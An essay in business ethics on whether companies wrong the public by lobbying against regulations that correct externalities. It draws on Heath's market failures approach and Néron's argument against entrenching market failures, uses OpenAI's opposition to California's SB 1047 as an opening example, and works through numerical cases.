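# Lobbying against risk regulation as exploitation of a market failure

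## Externalities, market failures and the ethics built on them

One claim in business ethics is that a firm wrongs the public when it uses political influence to block or weaken a law that would make it reduce, or pay for, a risk it imposes on other people. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow plans for preventing catastrophes, such as attacks that kill many people. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress rather than California, and the governor vetoed the bill a month later. Whether OpenAI did anything wrong depends on the details of the bill and of the company's conduct, and on what firms owe to people who are neither their customers nor their owners. The theory that addresses this last question most directly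 is the market failures approach, which the Toronto philosopher Joseph Heath has developed since 2004, taking most of its concepts from economics.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on third parties and that the price does not reflect. A standard example is a factory that empties its waste into a river. The factory pays for its labour and materials, but nobody compensates the people downstream for the dirty water. In *The Corporation's Place in Society*, Rauterberg traces the problem to property rights. A homeowner can keep trespassers off her land fairly easily, but she can hardly enforce a right to the clean air above her house, so the polluter never has to buy it from her.

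Many losses to outsiders are not externalities in this sense. In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue (2024) imagine a grower of red apples who loses her living when blue apples come into fashion. Economists call her loss a "pecuniary" externality because it reaches her through a change in prices. They do not count it as a market failure, since buyers have simply moved to something they like better. Endörfer and Larue think such losses can still matter morally, since their apple grower starves, and they criticize Heath's theory for not accommodating them. The distinction matters for the ethics of lobbying because a law that shields an established company from a cheaper rival does not correct an externality in this sense, even if the company would have suffered badly without the law.

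A firm can also impose a cost on people it has not yet harmed. The usual measure is expected cost, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage to its neighbours. The expected cost is $5 million a year, and the neighbours bear that risk even in years without an accident. If the company that owns the plant is legally liable for all the damage but is worth only $2 billion, it can lose at most $2 billion. Its own expected loss is therefore 1/10,000 of $2 billion, or $200,000 a year, and the other $4.8 million is an external cost.

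Now suppose a safety system becomes available that costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of an accident. It would prevent $2.5 million of expected damage a year, so it is well worth buying. But the company would receive only $100,000 of that saving, so it will not buy the system if it considers only its profits. A law requiring the company to install the system would be a corrective rule, meaning a law or regulation that makes a firm reduce, or pay for, a cost it imposes on others.

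The arithmetic is simpler than in most real cases. An expected cost is an average, and many people would pay more than that to avoid a small chance of ruin. A new technology may also have no accident record from which to estimate the probability.

The argument applies to AI only if the most capable systems create some chance of severe harm to people who neither build nor buy them, and if the developers would not bear all of the loss. This section assumes both conditions without trying to establish them. Some people in the field dispute this assumption because they find the catastrophic scenarios speculative, and others because they think liability law and the developers' own interest in safety already make developers account for most of the harm.

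### Market failure and two standards of efficiency

Economists' case for markets rests on a theorem that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. Under perfect competition, trade continues until nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, a state called Pareto-efficient. Perfect competition requires that buyers know what they are buying, that no seller is large enough to set prices, and that no costs fall on outsiders. A market failure occurs when one of these conditions fails and competition therefore produces an inefficient result. Real markets never meet all the conditions, and Heath, quoted by Endörfer and Larue, grants that by so strict a benchmark "markets always fail". In practice, what matters is how large a failure is and whether anybody can correct it at reasonable cost.

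Pareto efficiency is attractive because a change that helps some people and hurts nobody gives nobody grounds to object. Almost no regulation meets that standard. Rauterberg points out that even a law against fraud makes con artists worse off. Under the safety rule for the chemical plant, the neighbours gain $2.4 million a year in reduced risk, while the company spends $1 million and saves $100,000 in expected liability. The company ends up $900,000 a year worse off, so the rule is not a Pareto improvement.

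The rule does pass a looser test, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which amounts to cost-benefit analysis. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Here, the neighbours could cover the company's $900,000 loss and keep $1.5 million.

Heath calls his theory "Paretian". Moriarty (2019), in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, objects that nearly every real-world state of affairs is already Pareto-efficient, because nearly every change would hurt someone, so the label hardly separates good arrangements from bad ones. Heath himself concedes that "literal Pareto improvements are few and far between", and Moriarty concludes that Heath is really relying on the cost-benefit standard and ought to say so. Blunden (2021), in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*, defends the label,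 arguing that breaking up a monopoly hurts the monopolist but also moves prices closer to real costs, which allows more exchanges that benefit both sides. On this reading, Pareto efficiency remains the purpose of the whole system, even if individual corrections to it leave someone worse off.

Blunden's defence may well be right about the purpose of markets, but it is of little help in judging a single safety law. That requires weighing gains against losses, and of the two standards, only the looser cost-benefit one can give an answer. Under that standard, the plant's owner can lose $900,000 a year without being compensated, and he has grounds to object even if the neighbours could have compensated him. Anyone who defends the rule must therefore also make a moral claim that cost-benefit analysis cannot establish, which is that the owner was never entitled to money he saved by leaving the risk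 with other people.

The cost-benefit standard also limits what a law may require. If a second safety system cost $3 million a year and halved the remaining risk, it would prevent only $1.25 million of expected damage, so a law requiring it would waste money. Endörfer and Larue similarly point out that people downriver from the factory who also buy its goods might prefer some pollution and lower prices to clean water and higher prices. An external risk therefore does not justify every rule against it.

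### From efficiency to ethics

Heath starts from the observation that markets permit behaviour that would be shabby almost anywhere else. Firms try to take each other's customers, and nobody expects them to feel sorry about it. The law even requires rivalry, and managers of competing companies who agree to charge the same price can go to prison. Heath explains this by describing the market as a "staged competition", a phrase central to *Joseph Heath, Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Brennan's review of Heath's 2014 book. A society sets firms against each other because competition pushes prices down towards costs and steers resources to what people want. Managers may simply try to win, and do not have to aim at that result any more than baseball players have to aim at maximizing fun.

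This justifies the pursuit of profit only where competition produces efficient results. Heath (2006), in *Business Ethics without Stakeholders*, cites Arrow's 1973 remark about firms that pollute or that know more than their customers: "The classical efficiency arguments for profit maximization do not apply here". A company that raises its profits by dumping waste has moved a cost onto someone else, and it cannot excuse this by appealing to the benefits of competition.

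Heath thinks the main job of market regulation is to prevent market failures, but he calls the law "a somewhat blunt instrument". Regulators are slow to notice new practices and often lack the information to write a good rule. Enforcement also costs money, and as Blunden explains the view, the state should step in only where the gain in efficiency exceeds the cost of administering the rule. Some ways of exploiting a market failure will therefore always be both legal and profitable.

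For Heath, ethics takes over at that point. Managers may use only the profitable strategies that would be available under perfect competition, even if the law allows others. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*, roughly paraphrases this as a legal and moral duty to obey the laws that exist and a purely moral duty to obey the ones that should exist. He warns against reading it as a ban on all profit from market failure. A patent, for example, is a monopoly that the state creates deliberately so that inventors can recover their costs. Similarly, a newcomer who undercuts the incumbents in an overpriced market profits from a lack of competition while helping to end it.

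Heath explains the resulting outlook through sport. The golden rule does not govern moves within a contest, so a football player about to kick the winning field goal should not stop to wonder how he would feel if the other team did that to him. Nor should a petrol station owner about to cut prices wonder how he would feel if the station across the road did the same. Sport still has standards of fair play that go beyond the rulebook, because no rulebook foresees every trick. An athlete who takes a new drug before the authorities ban it breaks no rule but defeats the purpose of the race.

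In business, Heath draws the corresponding line between "preferred" and "non-preferred" strategies. The preferred ones are the ways of making money that competition is meant to reward: inventing a product, improving it, or selling it for less. Polluting and hiding a product's defects are non-preferred. They can be just as profitable, and a firm that relies on them may beat a rival that makes a better product. In the 2014 book he turned the distinction into ten imperatives for managers, which Blunden reproduces. In paraphrase, except for the seventh, which is in Heath's own words, they are:

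1. Keep negative externalities to a minimum.
2. Compete on price and quality alone.
3. Narrow the gap between what the firm knows and what its customers know.
4. Do not take advantage of shareholders who are too scattered to keep watch on management.
5. Do not put up barriers that keep new competitors out.
6. Do not use the profits of one line of business to drive rivals out of another.
7. "Do not oppose regulation aimed at correcting market imperfections."
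8. Do not ask the state for tariffs or other protection from competition.
9. Take prices as the market sets them.
10. Do not behave opportunistically towards customers or other firms.

Heath addresses these duties to managers, as part of a professional code like those of doctors and lawyers. Von Kriegstein thinks they bind shareholders first, since shareholders are the ones who seek to profit from the market. In his view, managers inherit the duties as the shareholders' agents, because nobody may hire another person to do what he may not do himself. Forrester (2024), in *The Generalized Market Failures Approach*, extends the duties to everyone who takes part in a market, including consumers and workers. These differences matter little for the ethics of lobbying, because on any of these views the people who decide what a company does in politics are under the duty.

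A more serious doubt is whether the imperatives hold in real markets at all. In an economy with many market failures, removing one can make matters worse, which is known as the "problem of the second best". Heath therefore treats his list as rules of thumb to check against the facts of the particular market.

### Lobbying

Most of the ten imperatives concern what a firm does in the market, but the seventh and eighth concern what it does in politics. Heath gives these two little more than a line each; the philosopher Pierre-Yves Néron extended the approach to corporate political activity. A company breaks the seventh when it fights a law that would remove an inefficiency, and the eighth when it asks for a law, such as a tariff, that creates one.

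Companies can fight a law in many ways, and a narrow definition of lobbying would miss most of them. Brennan describes rent seeking, the pursuit of private advantage through government, as any non-criminal activity other than voting that aims to secure a benefit by changing laws or how officials apply them. Without the reference to private advantage, this description also works for lobbying in general. It covers meeting with and writing to lawmakers and regulators, working through trade associations, spending on election campaigns, and using advertising or commissioned research to turn the public against a bill. It excludes bribery, which is a crime and wrong for other reasons.

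Under this definition, lobbying is not bad in itself. A company that presses for a tax on its own industry's pollution is lobbying, and so is one that warns a legislature about a drafting error. But Blunden observes that much corporate lobbying is rent seeking, for subsidies or for rules that hurt competitors, and that it moves wealth around without creating any. The definition is broad, which matters most when a company acts through others. If its executives praise a safety bill in public while the company pays a trade association to defeat it, the company is lobbying against the bill.

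## The argument against lobbying to keep a market failure in place

Néron, once a postdoctoral fellow under Heath in Toronto, worked out the reasons behind Heath's brief rule against opposing corrective regulation. Néron (2015), in *Rethinking the Ethics of Corporate Political Activities in a Post-Citizens United Era*, argues that the terms on which society lets companies compete for profit also limit what they may do in politics. (*Citizens United* is the 2010 decision in which the US Supreme Court gave corporations the same right as individuals to spend money on election advertising.)

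Néron begins by granting that corporate lobbying is presumptively legitimate, and he gives three arguments for this. The first is that people may form groups and speak through them, and a corporation is one such group. The second, which comes from James Madison and his followers, is that democracy benefits when many interests compete, because they keep one another in check and lawmakers learn things they would not otherwise know. The third, which Néron calls "extensionist", is that self-interest serves the public in politics just as it does in the market, so a company should press its financial interests in both. The business ethicists Hamilton and Hoch go further. They think a responsible company has a duty to lobby, because lobbying benefits its workers and suppliers as well as its owners.

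The extensionist argument is Néron's main target. He also discusses two more familiar criticisms of corporate lobbying: that it undermines the equality of citizens and that it falls short of good corporate citizenship. But he thinks his own approach explains more clearly which political goals a company may pursue.

Parts of the idea are older. By Néron's account, Heath found it suggested in Baumol and Batey Blackman's *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue* (1992). The philosopher Wayne Norman observed in 2011 that a company that changes a regulation can do much more damage than a single "renegade" that behaves badly in the market, because the regulation governs the whole industry. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

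1. Society permits firms to act as rivals, in ways that would be wrong elsewhere, only on condition that the rivalry tends to produce efficient results.
2. This permission covers competing within the rules of the market. It does not cover rewriting those rules for gain.
3. A firm that profits by exploiting a market failure breaks the terms of the permission.
4. A firm that blocks a corrective rule preserves a market failure for its whole industry.
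5. Blocking a corrective rule therefore breaks the terms too, and more gravely than one firm's exploitation of the failure.

### Why firms may compete at all

Néron describes the permission as a moral licence that holds only while the market tends to achieve its purpose. The licence is also limited to one setting, a point he takes from Dominic Martin, who writes of "contained rivalry". It depends on rules because people who want to win easily turn to unhealthy ways of winning, and somebody has to stop them.

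People who hold a view often associated with Milton Friedman will reject the argument's starting point, that companies need a licence to seek profit. On this view, managers should seek profit because they are looking after other people's property and the owners want a return. People may trade what they own, and the efficiency of the result is a bonus. But a right to use one's own property hardly includes a right to endanger other people's, so a firm believer in ownership has little reason to defend companies that impose risks on their neighbours without compensating them.

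The condition itself causes more trouble, because no real market is perfectly competitive. If the licence lapses wherever a market is inefficient, no company has ever had it. Steinberg (2017) argues in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* that Heath's theory gives managers no ethical guidance in imperfect markets. Endörfer and Larue see a dilemma. Managers who may make only efficient bargains need information that nobody in a real market has, but Heath's fallback standard, which permits any bargain that benefits both parties, is too lenient.

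Endörfer and Larue would revise Heath's licence to let people make mutually beneficial deals as long as they do not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and do not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. This version is easier to defend than his and is strong enough to support the case against lobbying over serious risks, but it narrows the argument. The argument then applies to a company that fights a rule to prevent deadly accidents, but probably not to one that fights a labelling rule worth a few cents to each customer.

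### Playing to win and changing the rules

Néron borrows an example from Daniel Finn's book *The Moral Ecology of Markets* to show that a licence to compete does not extend to politics. Before the invention of artificial ice, universities in the northern United States dominated college ice hockey because they had the longest winters. Suppose they now press the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs college sport, to make every team practise outdoors on natural ice, though official games could still take place indoors. The rule would restore the northern universities' old superiority, and they may or may not have the votes to pass it. Finn thinks they would clearly not be morally justified in trying.

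It is acceptable for teams to play to win because the rules are supposed to make winning depend on skill. The northern proposal would make winning depend on the weather, so that reason does not support the proposal. Likewise, the reasons for letting companies seek profit do not support a company's attempt to gain from a change in the law that makes its market work less well.

The example is persuasive partly because the proposal is so bad. If fumes in indoor rinks were making players ill, the northern universities would gain just as much from a rule requiring outdoor practice, but they would do nothing wrong by proposing it. Whether changing a rule is wrong therefore depends on the effect on the game, not on self-interest. Néron accepts this when he says that some of the teams' proposals might improve college hockey. The second step of the argument is safest if it claims only that a company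 cannot justify its lobbying by pointing to the benefits of competition.

Finn's universities also want to replace a good rule with a bad one, which resembles asking for a tariff, whereas a company that fights a safety law wants the rules to stay as they are. For a closer example, suppose the NCAA wanted every rink to install leak detectors for ammonia, which many rinks use to cool the ice and which can poison the neighbours. The universities with the oldest rinks campaign against the proposal because they would have to spend the most. They want to keep the current rules, but like Finn's universities, they are using influence to secure an advantage that has nothing to do with playing well. Their campaign also puts people who live near the rinks at risk.

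Self-interested politics is not wrong just because the market's licence for self-interest does not extend to it. Tenants vote for rent control and farmers write to legislators about subsidies, and few people think they need a special licence to do so. The argument also needs the premise that, without the excuse of competition, ordinary morality applies and condemns exposing other people to serious danger to save money. I don't find this premise stated outright in Néron's paper, but without it the argument shows only that one defence of lobbying fails.

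He comes close to it when he describes the licence as a departure from a general morality of cooperation and solidarity, which presumably applies again where the licence ends.

An extensionist could reply that politics has its own invisible hand, the competition between interests that Madison described. That justification would also be conditional, because it works only if the people on each side can organize. Néron's example is the Global Climate Coalition, a group of mainly American oil, coal and car companies that lobbied against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and tried to discredit climate scientists. The people climate change will harm most, many of them not yet born, could hardly form a rival coalition.

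### From exploiting a failure to preserving it

Néron illustrates plain exploitation with olive oil. Most buyers cannot tell pure olive oil from olive oil mixed with cheaper soybean or hazelnut oil, and he reports that a third of the European olive oil sold in Canada in 2006 and 2007 was adulterated. He objects to the producers profiting from their customers' ignorance, not to their wish for profit.

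Suppose the same producers also campaigned against a law that required testing. Néron calls this the "entrenchment" of a market failure and considers it one of the most morally troubling things companies do. He argues briefly that if firms must not exploit market failures, they must not create them through politics either, and he then treats preserving a failure the same way as creating one.

A company that defeats a pollution bill does more than decline to help, because it stops somebody else from helping. A critic could object to the last step of the argument on the grounds that the air is no dirtier than it was before. But the same could be said of a man on a pier who talks the lifeguard out of throwing a rope to a swimmer in trouble, since he leaves the swimmer in no more danger than before. The company has less excuse than he does, because it produces the danger itself.

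A company can lobby to preserve a market failure without exploiting it. It might fight a safety law, win, and then install the safeguard anyway. In an economic model by de Bettignies and Robinson, this kind of conduct can be profitable. Some employees in the model want to correct social ills, and firms capture part of the value those employees create by doing so. In some settings, firms therefore do best by lobbying for inefficient rules and then behaving responsibly under them. A company's good record under weak rules thus does not show that it acted well in politics, since its lobbying may have left less scrupulous rivals free to do harm.

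### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to release a product that is worth $300 million to the company and its customers combined. The release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $200 billion, so their expected loss is $200 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million would halve the chance of an accident. For simplicity, assume that the company would pay for the safeguard itself and would owe outsiders nothing after an accident.

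| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the company and its customers | 300 | 300 |
| Cost of the safeguard | 0 | 30 |
| Expected loss to outsiders | 200 | 100 |
| Net benefit to society | 100 | 170 |

The product is worth releasing with or without the safeguard. The safeguard would make society better off by 70, but a company that cares only about profit will leave it out. A legislature is considering a law that would require it, and the company can lower the law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points by spending 2 on lobbying. This saves the company a fifth of the safeguard's cost of 30, or 6 in expectation, for a net gain of 4. Outsiders lose a fifth of the 100 that the safeguard would have saved them, or 20, so society as a whole loses 16.

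Lobbying is profitable for the company even though its gain is small compared with the harm. It would stay profitable until the campaign cost 6.

The result depends on the law being a good one. If the safeguard cost 120 and still saved outsiders only 100, the same campaign would gain the company 22 and cost outsiders 20, leaving society 2 better off. The outsiders would still have a complaint, but the company would not be preserving an inefficiency, so Néron's argument would not apply.

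The numbers also help to test the claim that blocking a rule is graver than exploiting a failure. If no law exists and the company leaves out the safeguard, society loses 70, compared with 16 from the lobbying, which only shifts the odds of the law passing. Norman's point about whole industries can reverse this comparison. If the law would bind ten such companies, the same campaign costs outsiders 200 and saves the companies a total of 58 after the cost of the lobbying, so society loses 142. With these figures, lobbying becomes more harmful than leaving out the safeguard if the law would cover five or more companies. "More gravely" is therefore true of an influential company in a large industry, but it may be false of a minor company whose letter to a legislator changes almost nothing.

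### What companies should do instead

Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, thinks companies should stay out of politics altogether. Néron shares much of his scepticism but does not go that far, because governments cannot write good rules without information from the companies that must follow them. He thinks companies have a duty to supply that information when a rule would correct a market failure in their own industry, and a duty to support good rules. Olive oil producers, for example, would act responsibly by pressing for better monitoring and labelling, and energy companies by supporting laws to reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

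Néron would also hold most corporate speech to the standards of truth that apply to advertising, which are stricter than those for political speech. He mentions a lawsuit against Nike over an allegedly deceptive public relations campaign. Nike argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the campaign, but the California Supreme Court disagreed in 2002. Néron considers false statements in a company's social responsibility report to be false advertising.

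Some corporate political activity falls outside the theory. In 2008 Apple and Google gave money to opponents of Proposition 8, a California ballot measure to ban same-sex marriage. No market failure was at stake, so Néron regards the donations as permissible but not required. He admits that his approach may not offer the best reasons for permitting them.

Heath also admits that the view is "rather demanding" and would radically change how companies behave, and he calls its implications almost utopian by the standards of current business practice. But a duty not to block a good rule costs a company much less than a duty to campaign for one. In the example with one company, refraining from lobbying costs the company 4. If it instead spent 2 on a campaign that raised the law's chances of passing by 20 points, it would lose 8, counting the expected cost of the safeguard, while society would gain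 12. A manager could reasonably think that a duty to pay for such campaigns is too demanding, especially if every worthwhile rule gave rise to one. A company can have the first duty without the second. One could also hold that a company acts wrongly in blocking the rule but has an excuse, which would reduce the blame without removing the duty.

Néron's other answer to the charge of excessive demands is less convincing. Citing Heath, he says the approach is meant to clarify what follows from a public commitment to efficiency, including which laws should restrict lobbying and election spending, and not to apply directly to managers' decisions. Taken strictly, this would mean that the theory could guide legislators but could not show that any particular company had done wrong. Yet Néron also writes about what corporations are obliged to do. The two statements are consistent if the theory provides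 general rules, such as not opposing corrective regulation, that managers can follow without working out the efficient result each time.

### Market failure or government failure?

The Georgetown philosopher Peter Jaworski accepts most of Heath's theory but thinks it misdescribes harm that companies do through politics. He first made the objection in a short commentary, *Moving Beyond Market Failure* (2013), and then developed it at length in *An Absurd Tax on our Fellow Citizens* (2013). The latter title is Adam Smith's phrase for the higher prices that merchants can charge when they narrow competition. In that paper, Jaworski agrees that managers should not seek tariffs or quotas that make markets less efficient.

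Jaworski objects that Heath treats the damage from a tariff as a market failure. Economists normally classify an inefficiency as a market or government failure by its immediate cause. The state imposes the tariff, so the result is a government failure. He proposes renaming the theory the "market and government failures approach" and adding a duty not to press officials to make markets less efficient.

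Heath uses the terms differently. As Jaworski explains, this usage comes from a branch of economics that distinguishes market exchanges from transactions that an organization administers, such as a manager's allocation of work inside a firm. "Market" here refers to the kind of transaction that goes wrong, regardless of who caused the problem. A steel tariff makes the buying and selling of steel inefficient, so it counts as a market failure even though a government imposed it.

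Heath replied to Jaworski's commentary in *Market Failure or Government Failure?* (2013). His central claim is that companies should respect the spirit of the market's rules where the letter falls short, and in a passage that Néron quotes, he restates it without relying on either label. Néron adds that Heath acknowledged in the reply that his approach could have the implications for corporate politics that Néron draws from it.

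Jaworski thinks the label matters because it indicates who is mainly responsible. If the failure is the government's, a company might say that preventing it is the government's job. He imagines Lloyd Blankfein, then the head of Goldman Sachs, arguing that banks should take whatever they can legally get from the state and leave the care of public money to public officials, just as patients seek the best treatment and leave medical ethics to doctors. Jaworski rejects this excuse. He agrees that officials who hand out wasteful favours commit the primary wrong, but points out that a patient who pressures a doctor into prescribing painkillers also does wrong.

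The comparison fits lobbying through favours better than lobbying through arguments. If a legislator votes against a safety law because a company's experts convinced her that it would not work, she may not have betrayed anyone's trust. If the experts misled her, she is like a doctor whose patient lied about his symptoms, and most of the blame belongs to the company.

Heath and Jaworski disagree less about rent seeking than Néron suggests. Néron presents his paper partly as a defence of Heath against Jaworski, and he writes that Jaworski sees no problem with rent seeking. Jaworski defines rent seeking neutrally, as profit seeking in which political actors decide who gets the gain, which leaves open whether it does harm. But he supports a default moral prohibition on it if it reliably wastes resources. He allows exceptions where it would benefit society, but warns that managers are biased judges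 of when it would.

His objection also fits tariffs better than blocked safety laws. A tariff makes a working market less efficient. But when a factory pollutes a river and its owners defeat a bill to stop it, the factory is still the immediate cause of the dirty water, so the pollution is a market failure by Jaworski's own test. The legislature's inaction adds a government failure. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) classify such cases similarly. They list capture by lobbies as one cause of government failure and uncorrected externalities as one result, and they use environmental regulation as an example of a "twin failure".

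Heath and Jaworski would therefore both tell a manager not to fight a good corrective rule, and would disagree only about what to call the wrong. Jaworski's amendment is more useful when the rule is bad. Heath's wording protects any regulation "aimed at" correcting a market imperfection, which could include one that costs more than it saves. If the theory also counts government failures, the manager has to consider the rule's likely effects, and the company in the example could oppose a law requiring the safeguard that costs 120. Heath could reach the same answer from his concern with efficiency, but he would have to read his imperative less literally.

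## Who is wronged, and other grounds for the same duty

Néron argues that a licence to compete does not cover keeping a market failure in place, and measures the damage from lobbying by what society loses. But a loss to society need not wrong anybody. Suppose a factory owner puts off buying a $30 million machine that would save him $100 million in repairs. He wastes $70 million, the same amount society lost in the worked example when the company left out its safeguard. Nobody else has a grievance against him, because the money was his. If the people the company endangered do have a grievance, something other than the size of the loss must explain it.

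### Acting wrongly and wronging someone

Philosophers call a duty owed to a particular person a directed duty. A man who borrows a friend's car and sells it breaches such a duty to the friend. The friend can complain on his own behalf, demand the money or let the matter go, while a stranger who disapproves can do none of these things. An act may also be wrong without breaching a directed duty, as when a woman burns a great painting she owns and takes nothing from anybody. If blocking a corrective rule breaches a directed duty, there are people who could have made the blocking acceptable by consenting to it and who can now demand amends.

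On Néron's account, the wronged party is most naturally the public, since society grants the licence. But the public includes the company's shareholders and customers, who may gain from the lobbying, and efficiency concerns only total gains and losses. In *Justice Failure*, Singer (2016) argues for a related reason that efficiency alone cannot support business ethics. In economic theory, a market can reach many efficient results depending on what people own at the start, and the state is supposed to secure a fair one through taxes and transfers. Where the state fails to do so, Singer thinks managers should avoid profiting from the injustice, just as they should avoid profiting from market failures. It would then matter whether the people living beside a dangerous plant were already poor.

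The people exposed to the danger have the clearest complaint. The company's campaign cost them $20 million in expected losses. That is only $2 for each of 10 million people, but the $2 may represent a small chance of death. Citizens can also complain that the company had far more say than they did, even if they live nowhere near the danger. According to an article in the IPS Journal, the people wronged by lobbying are often consumers, who have less access to decision-makers than particular businesses do.

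Competitors may also have a complaint. A rival that has already installed the safeguard has paid for something the lobbying company has not, and may lose customers as a result. Losing customers to a cheaper product is not normally unjust, but this product is cheaper because strangers bear some of the risk of making it. Competitors have no such complaint if the whole industry joined the campaign, so their complaint cannot be the main ground for the duty.

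### Bowie's charge of inconsistency

In *Morality, Money, and Motor Cars* (1990), Norman Bowie argues that companies should not lobby against environmental laws, although he allows them to take part in most other legislation. He thinks companies have no duty to pollute less than the law allows, because the public has accepted the harm from legal pollution, much as it accepts cars that are less safe than they could be. Consumers weigh safety and clean air against cost when they shop, and legislators do so when they pass laws. But a company that defends its pollution this way has left the decision to consumers and legislators, so it contradicts itself if it then uses its influence to interfere with that decision.

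He also points out that environmental laws start at a disadvantage because their costs fall immediately on a few companies, while the benefits come later and are spread over many people, so politicians gain little by passing them. In the worked example, the company will certainly notice the safeguard's $30 million cost, but most of the 10 million outsiders won't notice the roughly $10 it would save each of them.

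The public has probably not accepted legal pollution. A shopper who pays extra for a cleaner product gets only a tiny share of the cleaner air, and does best if everybody else pays instead. People also buy things they would vote against as citizens. These objections weaken Bowie's claim that companies may pollute up to the legal limit, but they strengthen his case against lobbying, because if people cannot express their wish for clean air by shopping, they can express it only through politics.

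The charge of inconsistency is easier to escape. It applies only to a company that has used the excuse, so a company that already does more than the law requires might oppose a bill without contradicting itself. Leaving a decision to others also does not always require silence. Someone who agrees to let a court settle a dispute may still argue their side, though they may not bribe the judge or forge evidence.

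Bowie later moved partway towards this position. He permitted lobbying against a rule that would put a company at an unfair disadvantage, unless the rule corrects an externality from which the company has profited. He also wanted lobbyists to rely on scientific evidence. On this view, a coal-burning utility may insist that a law against acid rain apply to the whole industry, but it may not object that the law helps natural gas producers, because its advantage over them came from pollution that harmed other people.

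Inconsistency also has no obvious victim. Drawing on Kant, Marc Cohen and John Dienhart argue that the victims are citizens, because a company that interferes in such decisions fails to respect them as people entitled to make those decisions. The objection then concerns what the company does to other people's political standing rather than what it has said.

### Political equality

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin set out three requirements of democracy, which Néron applies to corporate lobbying. Citizens must be able to exchange reasons about their common life, the people rather than officials or elites must be in charge, and everyone must have an equal opportunity to take part. A company can violate the first by paying for an "Astroturf" organization, a front group that poses as a movement of ordinary citizens. It can violate the third just by spending a lot of money. John Rawls similarly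 wrote that political liberties should have "fair value", meaning that rich and poor people should have roughly the same chance to influence elections and hold office.

This kind of unfairness can occur without bribery. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that barred corporations from spending their general funds on candidates, citing the "corrosive and distorting effects of immense aggregations of wealth". Dworkin thought the court was concerned more with the equality of citizens than with favours for cash. *Citizens United* overturned the decision twenty years later, but a company can have a moral duty not to do something the law permits.

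Néron cites conflicting evidence on how far money distorts politics. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in 2014 that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence on US policy, while average citizens had little or none. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues argued in 2003 that campaign donations are mostly a form of consumption, which donors enjoy for its own sake, rather than an investment in legislation. If they are right, donations do less damage to equality than critics think. But this explanation is less plausible for a company that hires lobbyists to defeat a particular bill.

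Alzola (2013), in *Corporate Dystopia*, tries to make the objection depend less on such findings. He argues that the wrongness of corporate political activity has little to do with its social consequences. An unequal opportunity is unfair even if the favoured party fails to exploit it, just as a head start in a race is unfair even if the runner who gets it trips.

The problem with the argument from equality is that it applies regardless of what a company wants. A company that spends $50 million to secure a good safety law drowns out other voices as much as one that spends $50 million to defeat it. Néron notes that the money Apple and Google gave to defend same-sex marriage in California puts egalitarians in an awkward position, since they may welcome the cause and still object to corporate funding for it. A small company that sends one letter against a safety bill, however, hardly dilutes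 anyone's voice. The argument therefore supports a duty to limit the amount of corporate influence, which differs from the duty not to block corrective rules, although a large campaign against a good rule would breach both.

### Good citizens, or no citizens at all

Theorists of corporate citizenship do care about a company's motives. Andrew Crane, Dirk Matten and Jeremy Moon use citizenship as a metaphor for judging how companies take part in politics. A good citizen does not always put private interest first. Leonard Weber argues that corporate lobbyists must also acknowledge that the public good sometimes overrides their own interests. A company that fights a safety law purely to save money fails this test, even if it spends very little.

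What the test requires is less clear when people disagree about the public good. The developer of a medical technology may sincerely believe that a safety rule would delay cures, while the developer's opponents may just as sincerely believe that the rule would save more lives than the cures would. Both can claim to be good citizens. This is partly why Néron prefers efficiency as a standard. He also worries that calling companies citizens invites them to do more in politics and implies that they have the same standing as people.

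Sepe and Masconale raise a similar worry about companies that take up social causes. They argue that the resulting "corporate conformity" undermines the political freedom of people in the minority, especially employees, and endangers political equality on divisive issues. An employee who disagrees with her company's campaign may feel unable to say so. This is a problem even when the company's motives are public-spirited.

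Robert Reich draws the opposite conclusion from the citizenship theorists and wants companies out of politics altogether. In a 1998 article quoted in the *Wilson Quarterly*'s *Taming the Corporation*, he argues, much as Bowie does, that a company may not claim that its only job is to earn returns for shareholders, leave other social goals to the government, and then try to influence the policies that serve those goals. "It is not possible to have it both ways," he writes. Reich's version covers labour and social policy as well as the environment.

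In an interview published by Penguin Random House about his book *Supercapitalism*, Reich describes lobbying as an arms race in which competition forces companies to seek political favours because their rivals do, though many would gladly stop if the others did. He says the number of Washington lobbyists rose from 5,500 to more than 32,000 over 25 years. His remedies include strict limits on lobbying and a law that would give shareholders who object to their company's lobbying their share of the money spent on it, as a special dividend or extra stock.

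These are proposals for legislators, and Reich may not be able to accuse a company of wrongdoing as well. In *No Obligations* (2008), a column for the Bohemian, he writes that companies "aren't moral beings" and are right to play to win under the current rules. Yet he ends the column by asking readers to condemn large corporations for "polluting democracy". Reich could reconcile these claims by placing the duty on executives, since he thinks the law should punish the individuals who commit corporate crimes rather than the company. Otherwise his argument shows only that the law should change.

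Separating business from politics would also be difficult in practice. Lyon, in *The Meaning of Corporate Political Responsibility*, describes the two as deeply intertwined through flows of money and information. Reich would still allow individuals, including executives, to take part in politics. Néron cites Adam Bonica's finding that at least 83 percent of Fortune 500 executives and directors had made political donations. A company could therefore withdraw from politics while the people who run it kept funding the same candidates.

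### Danger without consent

Unlike the arguments so far, a more direct one gives special standing to the people exposed to the danger. People have a claim against anyone who puts them in serious danger for profit without their consent. Ten million people cannot negotiate with a company one by one, so they rely on a legislature to decide which dangers are acceptable and on what terms. If the company obstructs that decision, it wrongs them a second time, by taking away their means of protecting themselves.

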